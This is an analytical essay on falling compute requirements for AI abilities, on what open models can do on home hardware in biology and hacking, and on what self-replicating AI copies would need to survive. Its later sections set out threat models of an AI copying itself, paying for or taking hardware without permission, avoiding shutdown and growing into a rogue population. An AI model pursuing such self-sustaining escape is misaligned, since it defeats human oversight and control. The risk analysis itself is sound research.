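Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of these improvements may not work in larger models. Others have spread widely, including Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. It first appeared in the third record, and Chinese developers later used it to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

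### Catching up and moving the frontier

The standard historical estimate for larger language models comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who published it with Epoch AI in 2024. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction and fitted an equation relating a model's loss to its size, training data and year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year. The estimate covers pre-training, the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

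Frontier progress is how quickly the amount a leading developer can get from a given amount of compute increases. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls once someone has demonstrated it. Catch-up can be faster, because followers know the goal is achievable, may learn how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for the minimum compute a dangerous AI would need.

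The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a direct estimate of catch-up. The method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) goes as follows:

1. Take Epoch AI's estimate of each model's training compute, and its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
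2. Choose a score, such as 30, and list each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model.
3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

For models from 2023 to 2025, a weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed for a given ability fell 57-fold each year, rounded to 60 in the title. The author chose the weights by judgement. The median slope gives a 16-fold fall. For the following year, the author forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance of a rate between 2-fold and 200-fold.

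The range is wide because the individual results vary so much. The compute needed to score 50 fell only twofold a year, based on two models released a month apart, while the compute needed to score 45 apparently fell 30,000-fold. The method also selects the models with the lowest estimated compute, so it tends to select models whose compute was underestimated. An early version produced rates of about 200-fold because the database contained errors for a couple of models.

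Comparing two Alibaba models gives a simpler check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth as much compute to train, and did better on benchmarks. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year.

A reader suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result by setting the starting point too high. Leaving both out reduced the weighted rate from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. The reader still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and some test questions leak into the training data, but agreed with the author that threefold was too low for catch-up. The author predicted that matching a particular DeepSeek model a year later would take a twentieth of the original compute, and the reader predicted about a thirteenth.

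Newer models also reason at length before answering, so they take more compute to run, which offsets some of the saving in training compute. The author doesn't consider this important for catastrophic risk, because using a model for one task usually costs little compared with an attacker's budget. In one study, finding a way to exploit a software flaw cost about $24 per success.

Estimates based on text prediction may entirely miss this kind of progress. In November 2026 OpenAI published a pre-training measure of its models that is equivalent to loss. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, while GPT-6.2 improved much more on GPT-5.2. Apart from one larger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore seems to have come almost entirely from post-training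 and reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

### The falling cost of running a model

The cost of using a finished model has fallen too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected old price lists from the Internet Archive and calculated what it cost to run each model through a benchmark. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they had 138 prices for 93 models. They fitted this equation:

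log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is the date in years, and the logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The coefficient β₂ measures how the price of a fixed score changes over time. With natural logarithms, a value of −1.1 means the price falls to a third of its previous level each year.

They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Among these, the price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Some of that fall reflected cheaper chips and stronger competition. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's parameters and sell access to it, so profit margins should be thin. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found an improvement of about threefold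 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

Earlier estimates, based on price per token, were as high as 1,000-fold a year. The newer figure is lower partly because recent models write many more tokens to answer the same question. The rate also depends on the level of ability. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The data for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, included only 21 prices, too few to rule out the possibility that there was no progress.

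The price of using a given ability can fall threefold without the computer it needs shrinking to a third of the size. Many models now use mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. This saves computation, but the machine still has to hold all the parameters in memory.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
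| Gundlach, from the speedrun | error of a small GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold, or 2.2-fold with better data |
| MIRI | average score on ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, running cost | score on one benchmark | 2024–2025 | 3-fold, apart from hardware and competition |

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho's estimate comes to a 22,000-fold improvement from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that small models gained far less, which would mean that someone training on a single PC has benefited less than the largest companies.

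Researchers trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate savings multiply to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements saved only 7.9-fold because their effects overlapped. The researchers estimated that published improvements they hadn't tested would add less than another factor of 10, which puts the total saving for small training runs at under 100-fold.

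To explain the rest, they let the saving depend on the size of the training run. Suppose an old method uses C FLOP and a new one needs only C / f(C) to match it. Earlier work treated f as a constant for each improvement. For the change from LSTMs (older networks that read text one token at a time) to transformers, f rose with C, from 7.9 at an easy loss target to 29 at a harder one that required more compute.

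Extended to the largest compute budgets of 2023, their results account for a 3,360-fold improvement. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between bigger models and more text contributes 3.7. Everything else they included contributes a factor of about 2.6. These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters.

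Byrnes gives an example of how this can mislead. Suppose the transformer's advantage over an LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 compute budgets than at 2018 ones. Developers who adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips would appear to have made another tenfold algorithmic improvement if the baseline were an LSTM, but none if it were a 2018 transformer.

Small computers therefore benefit less from better training methods than the headline rates suggest. For a training run of about 10^18 FLOP, which an H100 at full speed would finish in 17 minutes, Gundlach estimates that training became 155 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or improved 1.6-fold a year. This slower progress limits what someone can train on a small computer, but it doesn't limit what they can run on one.

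### What one rate can hide

Three well-known estimates give nearly the same speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for training halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that training efficiency improves fourfold a year, which means halving every 6 months. The threefold yearly improvement in running cost means halving every 7.5 months. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the agreement is a coincidence, because the three figures combine different kinds of progress:

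- Core learning methods have probably improved less than tenfold since the transformer, or about 30% a year.
- New techniques let models handle much longer documents. Byrnes considers these very important but has no figure for them.
- Programmers tune the software to particular chips. This might save 20-fold compared with a hasty first version, but there is a ceiling, since a chip can't be more than 100% busy.
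- Better data includes text that companies pay experts to write and text that larger models generate.
- Some changes add abilities and don't simply save compute, such as training a model to reason or to understand images.

He thinks Amodei's figure probably counts some gains twice. For example, suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, but when it buys more, delays between chips reduce this to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. Anyone who already counts the extra chips as growth in compute should not also count this recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain.

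As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open-source model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from better data. These are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, and Byrnes, a physicist by training, says he has never trained a language model. Excluding hardware, the factors imply a 100-fold improvement in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

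Byrnes takes this history as weak evidence that once people adopt an approach, they soon get close to the best it can do with the data and hardware available. If so, a very large fall in the compute needed would require a different approach. He expects someone to find one that is closer to how the brain learns, and thinks it would need little compute from the start. If he is right, people could not foresee that fall by extending the trend for language models.

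### Small models with large teachers

Byrnes thinks good models have become cheaper to run mainly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. As the largest models improve, the small ones trained on their outputs improve too and begin to reach scores that once required a bigger model. This may also help explain why prices fell fastest for the highest scores.

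When a model is distilled, meaning trained on a larger model's output, MIRI's catch-up figures leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP on text from one that took 10^26 FLOP therefore appears to need a thousandth of the compute. In a later study, from 2025, Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, although developers often don't reveal whether a model is distilled. The MIRI analysis calls the exclusion a mistake, because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones.

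Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher depends on whether a teacher would be available. If a dangerous model already exists and outsiders can use it, they don't need to repeat its training, so the smaller figure is the right one. But if a treaty had prevented anyone from training a model that capable, there would be no teacher to learn from. Catch-up would then probably be slower than the rates from 2023 to 2025 suggest, and a limit on training compute would probably remain useful for longer.

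### How much further the requirement could fall

On the brain estimates above, an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need about 1,600 times less compute than a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a gain that large would take almost seven years, and at 20-fold a year it would take about two and a half. Gundlach thinks training efficiency in the speedrun could improve by several more powers of ten before levelling off, at least if the rules allowed bigger changes to the model's design.

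In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated that when AI first becomes able to do all AI research, software could still become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient. They based this partly on how little computation people need to learn, and assumed that human learning is well short of as efficient as possible. The range is wide because nobody has a theory of how efficient learning can be.

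Even if software could improve by the upper figure overall, the compute needed for a fixed ability could not fall that far. If a task now takes all of an H100's 10^15 FLOP/s, a 10^16-fold saving would leave one operation every ten seconds. Most of the gain would have to come from getting large computers to do far more. For a fixed task on a small machine, the savings would run out much earlier, as they did for chess programs on a 386.

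## What models on a single machine can already do

As the compute needed for a given ability falls, abilities that once required a data centre reach home computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long that takes by comparing the trend in scores of the world's best models with the trend for the best open-weight models that fitted on a single gaming graphics card. The second group trailed the first by an average of 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a broad exam), 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

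GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond in June 2023. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 36% and also did slightly better on LM Arena. Gemma has about one sixty-seventh of the parameters Epoch AI lists for GPT-4, and Epoch estimates that training it took a tenth as much compute (2.1 × 10^24 FLOP against 2.1 × 10^25).

Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest. Larger open models seem to have the same problem. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, whose questions are public, while three leading American models scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in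 another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and the American models scored between 60.7% and 80.1%.

Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models of any size were about 4 to 6 months behind on public tests in 2026, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Part of that difference may come from hosting, because private testers often run open models on outside companies' servers, some of which serve the models badly. If the lag also doubles on private tests for models that fit on one gaming card, those models trail by one to two years.

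| Models and test | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card, four public measures | August 2025 | 6 to 12 |
| Any size, Epoch's overall index | October 2025 | 3 |
| Any size, Epoch's overall index | May 2026 | 4 |
| Any size, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Any size, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Any size, assembling furniture from photos | September 2026 | 7 |
| Any size, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

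The four-month figure comes from Edwards and Emberson (2026), *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They estimate the average gap at 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and note that the true gap is probably larger when companies hold back their best models. The last row and the furniture test come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings that runs to late October 2026. The list has no newer figure for gaming cards. The lag for open models of any size is a poor substitute because the leading ones no longer fit on a gaming card.

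### Memory runs out before speed

Suppose a model has 10^12 parameters and uses 4 × 10^10 of them for each token. Each parameter it uses takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so producing a token takes about 8 × 10^10 FLOP. A gaming card that performs 10^14 FLOP/s could in principle produce 1,250 tokens a second, far faster than anyone can read.

But at 4 bits each, the parameters fill 500 gigabytes. Holding them would take 21 RTX 4090s, which have 24 gigabytes each, or 16 RTX 5090s, which have 32. Even with enough memory, an RTX 4090 would fall well short of 1,250 tokens a second, because it could read the 20 gigabytes of parameters used for each token only about 50 times a second.

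Epoch's calculation of what fits on one card includes two other uses of memory:

memory needed = parameters + cache + overhead

An RTX 4090 graphics card has 22.4 gibibytes (GiB) of memory (a gibibyte is 7% larger than a gigabyte). Epoch allows 2.0 GiB for overhead and 6.6 GiB for a cache covering about 8,000 tokens. The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. The remaining memory holds about 27 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each, a typical figure for 4-bit storage. On an RTX 5090, the limit is about 40 billion parameters.

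Models that reason at length need a bigger cache, so a model can fit on a card and still run out of memory during a long task. Epoch estimates that the cache takes 15 gibibytes for answers of 20,000 tokens, which would leave an RTX 4090 with room for only about 11 billion parameters, although programmers can shrink the cache.

Compression is the simplest way around the limit. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, and halving that seems to reduce quality very little. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and reproduced Z.ai's own scores on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics contest. At 4 bits a model usually remains useful, but Epoch says compressing further tends to reduce quality significantly. Further compression wouldn't be enough for the trillion-parameter model anyway, because even at one bit each, its parameters would almost fill the memory of four RTX 5090s.

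Distillation gets more ability out of the same memory. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek trained a version of it on the outputs of R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and that version scored 62%. However, a small model can still store far fewer facts than a large one. Well-trained models hold an estimated two bits of knowledge per parameter, so 27 billion parameters hold less than 7 gigabytes, while a trillion hold 250. A small model with internet access can look up some of what it lacks if it can identify what to search for.

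A mixture-of-experts model needs as much memory as an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, but it uses only some of them for each token. This saves both computation and bandwidth, which makes slow memory practical. In Epoch's comparison, such models do better than ordinary models that use as many parameters per token, but worse than ordinary models with as many parameters in total. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token. At 4 bits it takes up about 65 gigabytes, which is too much for a gaming card but fits in the ordinary memory of a well-equipped PC. That memory might supply 90 gigabytes a second, enough to generate about 30 tokens a second.

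A single machine can also be bigger than a gaming PC. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 819 gigabytes a second. It could hold all of R1 at 4 bits, and since R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, the bandwidth would allow about 40 tokens a second. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the trillion-parameter model.

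### Biology

Once a company has published a model's parameters, anyone can train the model further and remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous further training could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

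In biology, the strengthened model beat the expert baseline on long written answers. It fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of early 2025, on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. The two models scored about the same on average across four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

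According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached a "High" rating for biology or hacking. Other open models already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI thought releasing it would add little risk. Wallace and colleagues recognised a weakness in that argument, which is that a series of releases that each add only a little risk could eventually reach a dangerous level.

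By November 2026, several open models could answer biology questions better than most experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them, including gpt-oss-120b and Beam itself, which has 501 billion parameters.

| Test | Expert reference | Range for the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Routine molecular biology, 200 questions | 33% | 43% to 59% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens, 100 questions | 31% | 48% to 61% |

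Each expert answered only questions in their field, and the point of comparison is a score above the experts' median. A model got credit only if it selected every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

These high scores are weak evidence of how large a dangerous model must be, because a test that every model in the comparison passes can't show which of them would be useful to someone in a laboratory. The strongest closed models also score too high for such tests to be informative. In SecureBio's April 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on question-answering tests, while its results on tasks it had to carry out itself were strong but less conclusive.

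Answering questions also does not establish that a model can help someone complete an experiment, as Reflection AI itself points out. The company's small trial with novices found no material uplift from Beam. This result is only mildly reassuring, because a small trial can easily miss a modest effect and Reflection AI was deciding whether to release its own model.

There is less evidence about models that fit on a gaming card. OpenAI's worst-case study focused on gpt-oss-120b rather than the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which does fit. A single H100 can hold a model that answers many questions about pathogens better than the typical specialist, but nobody has yet shown that the model can help a novice complete the practical work. Byrnes's view that a gaming PC could run an AI capable of starting a pandemic still depends on estimates he based on the brain.

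### Specialised biology models

Models trained on proteins or DNA take far less compute than the largest language models. Training normally takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025 with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the larger version of Evo 2, a DNA model, took about as much computation as Google used for Gemma 2 27B, and less than a two-hundredth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4. The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, fits on a gaming graphics card. The protein model AlphaFold 2 took roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, which one H100 at full speed would perform in five weeks.

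These models can be useful for harmful purposes as well as medical ones. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing how well such models represent the genetic sequences of viruses and predict virulence and the effects of mutations. The tests are meant to check whether developers' precautions, such as leaving viruses that infect humans out of Evo 2's training data, still work once other people have the parameters. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found safeguards in only 3% of them.

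On its own, a model like Evo 2 is of little use to a novice. It takes a sequence and returns a prediction or another sequence, so the user has to know what to ask and what to do with the answer. A language model could supply some of that knowledge. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several such tools throughout a project, from planning experiments to improving the results. The hardware needed to run the combination would then depend mainly on the size of the language model required to manage the work. Regulators would learn little about the danger if they knew only how much compute went into the biology model.

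### Finding flaws in software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a limited-access model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Two days later, the security company AISLE updated a test of what small models could do. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the exact code that contained one of the flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system, with some background on where the code's input came from. All eight recognised the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B, which are each small enough to run on an RTX 5090 graphics card.

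The models of gaming-card size did much worse on a subtler flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, another operating system. Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe, and the other two missed most or all of the problem. The larger gpt-oss-120b explained it fully. After a reader objected that a useful tool must also recognise safe code, Fort tested several of the models on a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. gpt-oss-120b was right every time, Qwen3 32B wrongly reported a flaw once, and gpt-oss-20b did so all three times.

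Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test, in which models had to search the whole file. Three leading closed models and two that Semgrep calls open-source each made eight attempts at each of the two flaws, and none fully identified either. Most did much better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function.

AISLE and Semgrep both sell security products, and AISLE's business benefits if people believe that the software around a model matters more than the model. But their results are compatible. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that people often cited AISLE's test as evidence that a cheap model could find the same flaws by searching a large program unaided, which the test did not show. Recognising an isolated flaw takes little compute, at least when the flaw is simple. Searching for one takes more, although an attacker could use conventional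 software to pick out suspicious functions and have a small model examine each one. The attacker would then have to spend time on every false alarm.

The best open models have moved closer to the frontier in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained beginner could do to ones for experts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, whereas in 2025 AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger difference at building working attacks from known flaws in Chrome's code. GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible milestones, while Mythos Preview achieved 57%.

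Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters of the successor model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. In October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Here again the fix showed where the flaw was, so the model didn't have to find it.

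All of this needs only a single server or an expensive desktop, and someone who wants to stay unnoticed can rent that hardware. None of it happened on a gaming card. Even the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would take up 160 gigabytes at 4 bits.

### Long tasks

Attacking a real organisation takes many steps, and an error at any of them can stop the attack. Smaller and open models fall further behind on such tasks than on short ones. AISI built a simulated company network with about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off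 alarms, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The evidence for gpt-oss-120b suggests that planning was the problem. Wallace and colleagues tested it on five simpler simulated networks, and it completed none without hints, even after its extra training. OpenAI's o3 also completed none without hints. The strengthened gpt-oss-120b misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools, guessed when it should have kept working, and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Better software around the model might fix some of these faults, as Dettmers's repairs did for his 8-billion-parameter coding model, so the failures don't show that a model of this size could never succeed.

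Some models do much better when they can run for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports on a study by Lyptus Research, which rated models by the length of the hacking tasks they could complete, measured in hours of human work. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. If small models improved as much, one running on a slow computer could make up for its size by running for days. At 50 tokens a second, a machine would need 2.3 days to write ten million tokens, and less if much of the total was text it only had to read.

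Extra attempts helped gpt-oss-120b less. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model didn't improve its scores on biology questions. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private on a downloaded copy of a program, but hundreds of failures on somebody else's network would probably expose the attacker.

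## What an AI would need to keep itself running

An attack may be over in a day, but an AI that keeps itself running needs hardware every hour of the year. Digital self-sufficiency requires:

- enough memory for its parameters
- machines with that much memory, which it rents, owns or uses without permission
- an income larger than the cost of the machines, unless somebody else pays

The cost of running a model depends mainly on its size. A 5-terabyte model would cost much more to run than a 20-gigabyte one.

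### Paying for 64 chips

A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at four bits per parameter. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least eight servers, or 64 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, about the going rate in January 2026, renting them for a year costs $1.1 million.

Prices have risen since then. The Russian report *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) puts the rent of an H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in August. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. At those October prices, the 64 chips would cost $175 to $226 an hour, or between $1.5 million and $2.0 million a year.

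Nearly all of that rent pays for the use of the hardware. Electricity for the chips would cost only about $59,000 a year, at 700 watts per chip and an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An AI that already had the chips would therefore need far less income than one that rented them.

Eight servers also leave 120 gigabytes for the cache and other overhead, which is probably too little for many long tasks at once. A ninth server would raise the bill to about $197 an hour at October's transaction price. If that allowed 50 copies to work at the same time, each would have to earn about $4 an hour to cover this. People might pay a very capable model much more than that for programming or research. But its customers could usually get similar work from a company legally running a similar model, so competition would push its prices down towards the cost of the hardware.

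Recent price changes would hurt a seller in that position. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had meanwhile agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. More efficient software probably explains part of the fall in token prices, but an independent AI would benefit from those efficiency gains only if it kept its own software up to date.

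### Paying for one gaming card

A 20-gigabyte model fits on one RTX 4090. The card draws 450 watts at full power, so a year's electricity costs about $590 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and somewhat more for the whole PC. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed the cheapest rental in September 2026 at 6 cents an hour, or about $530 a year. That is less than the $590 for electricity, so such offers are probably rare.

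| | 5-terabyte model | 20-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum hardware | 64 H100s | one RTX 4090 |
| Rent for a year | $1.5 million to $2.0 million | $530 at the very cheapest |
| Electricity for the chips | $59,000 | $590 |
| Income needed to cover rent | $175 to $226 an hour | 6 cents an hour or more |

Even the smaller bill is hard to cover by selling plain text. The card can generate about 50 tokens a second for one customer, or at most 1.6 billion a year. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that running open-weight models on fully used rented chips costs 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens. If competition held prices to that level, a year's output would bring in $190 to $550. Serving several customers each time the card reads the model from memory would help, but the card has at most 4 gigabytes left for their caches.

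Selling finished work would pay better. One $50 job a month would cover the electricity, and even a model that usually fails at long tasks might manage that. It would also need a way to receive the money and answer questions about its identity. A person could also pay the bill, perhaps without realising it, since a PC left on all the time adds only about $50 a month to a household's costs.

An AI could also avoid paying for computing power by using other people's machines without permission, as Playtech.ro's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* points out. The owners would then have a reason to look for the AI and remove it.

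### Tests of the separate skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests, to measure the skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. On 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble installing copies and keeping access to the machines, the skills that matter most for lasting a year. A real attempt would also require completing every step in order without anyone noticing. If an AI had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of five independent steps, it would complete all five in 8% of attempts. It could try again, but each failure might alert somebody. By late 2025, AISI had found no evidence that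 models tried to copy themselves without prompting.

Those results are now more than a year old. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a later laboratory demonstration of self-copying in which the best models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The researchers call their projection of how far copies might spread an upper limit.

Small models have also made progress toward self-replication. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* reports that, in research Anthropic published in October 2026, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters completed many of the separate steps, but completing the whole sequence remained the main barrier. Models of that size are about the largest that fit on an RTX 4090. Playtech.ro reports that Anthropic also ran a model on 15 cheap Android TV boxes linked together, but it ran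 slowly, which would reduce how much money it could earn.

Getting steady access to servers and paying for them are still serious obstacles outside the laboratory, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, which relays TechCrunch reporting from December 2026. Matthew Gray, a researcher at MIRI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in places already set up to run powerful models. An AI company has the servers and software and pays for the electricity, so a hidden copy there would need no income.

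### Would a small population grow?

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that people pay too little attention to AIs that can copy themselves and adapt, and that we may be approaching a point of no return. If a chip costs $1 an hour and an AI running on it can reliably earn more than that, the surplus can pay for another copy, which can do the same. Copies that are better at avoiding shutdown would last longer, so the population would become harder to remove even if nobody had designed it to be. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off eventually, and did not expect the first such AIs to kill everyone.

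How fast the population grows depends on its profits and its losses. If the copies spend all their income on hardware each month, then:

monthly growth factor = (income ÷ cost) × share of copies that survive

Suppose income exceeds cost by 10%. If no copies are shut down, the population doubles in a little over seven months. If people shut down 5% of the copies each month, doubling takes about 16 months, and if they shut down 10%, the population slowly shrinks. Modest but persistent policing could therefore stop a population with small profits, though not one with large profits or free hardware.

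Even with no losses, growth at that rate would not close the gap with the leading companies, because the record for the largest AI data centre also doubles about every seven months. If both trends continued, a population that started with 64 H100s when Colossus 2 held the record would stay about 23,000 times smaller than the largest site.

Sceptics add that the copies would have to improve as fast as the best commercial models, with far less hardware, while people tried to find them. The more chips they rented and the more money they handled, the easier they would be to notice. They would also compete with AI services that people run openly for profit. If a kind of work paid much more than the cost of the hardware, those services would expand and push down the price of that work.

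However, a rogue population may not need to develop improvements itself. It might steal them, or switch to each new open-weight model when a company publishes it, although the copies would then be replacing themselves with a different AI. Its rivals might also slow down. If governments restrained the leading companies but not the rogue population, the population would have more time to catch up.

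Much of the disagreement is about what the population has to achieve. Surviving in small numbers looks much easier than gaining a large share of the world's chips. For some dangers, survival would be enough, since an AI that can coach a novice through making a pathogen can do so on one machine. An AI trying to take power from governments would need to grow. Each new set of copies of the 5-terabyte model requires another 64 data-centre chips, which a supplier might notice. A 20-gigabyte model could run in millions of homes, but it has much less to sell and would be a weaker opponent.

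### One robot and a solar panel

Digital self-sufficiency lasts only as long as people keep the electricity on and the chip factories open. Byrnes asks what would happen without those people because the answer affects what a power-seeking AI would want. Such an AI has a strong reason not to start a pandemic while it depends on millions of workers, but it loses that reason once it can maintain itself.

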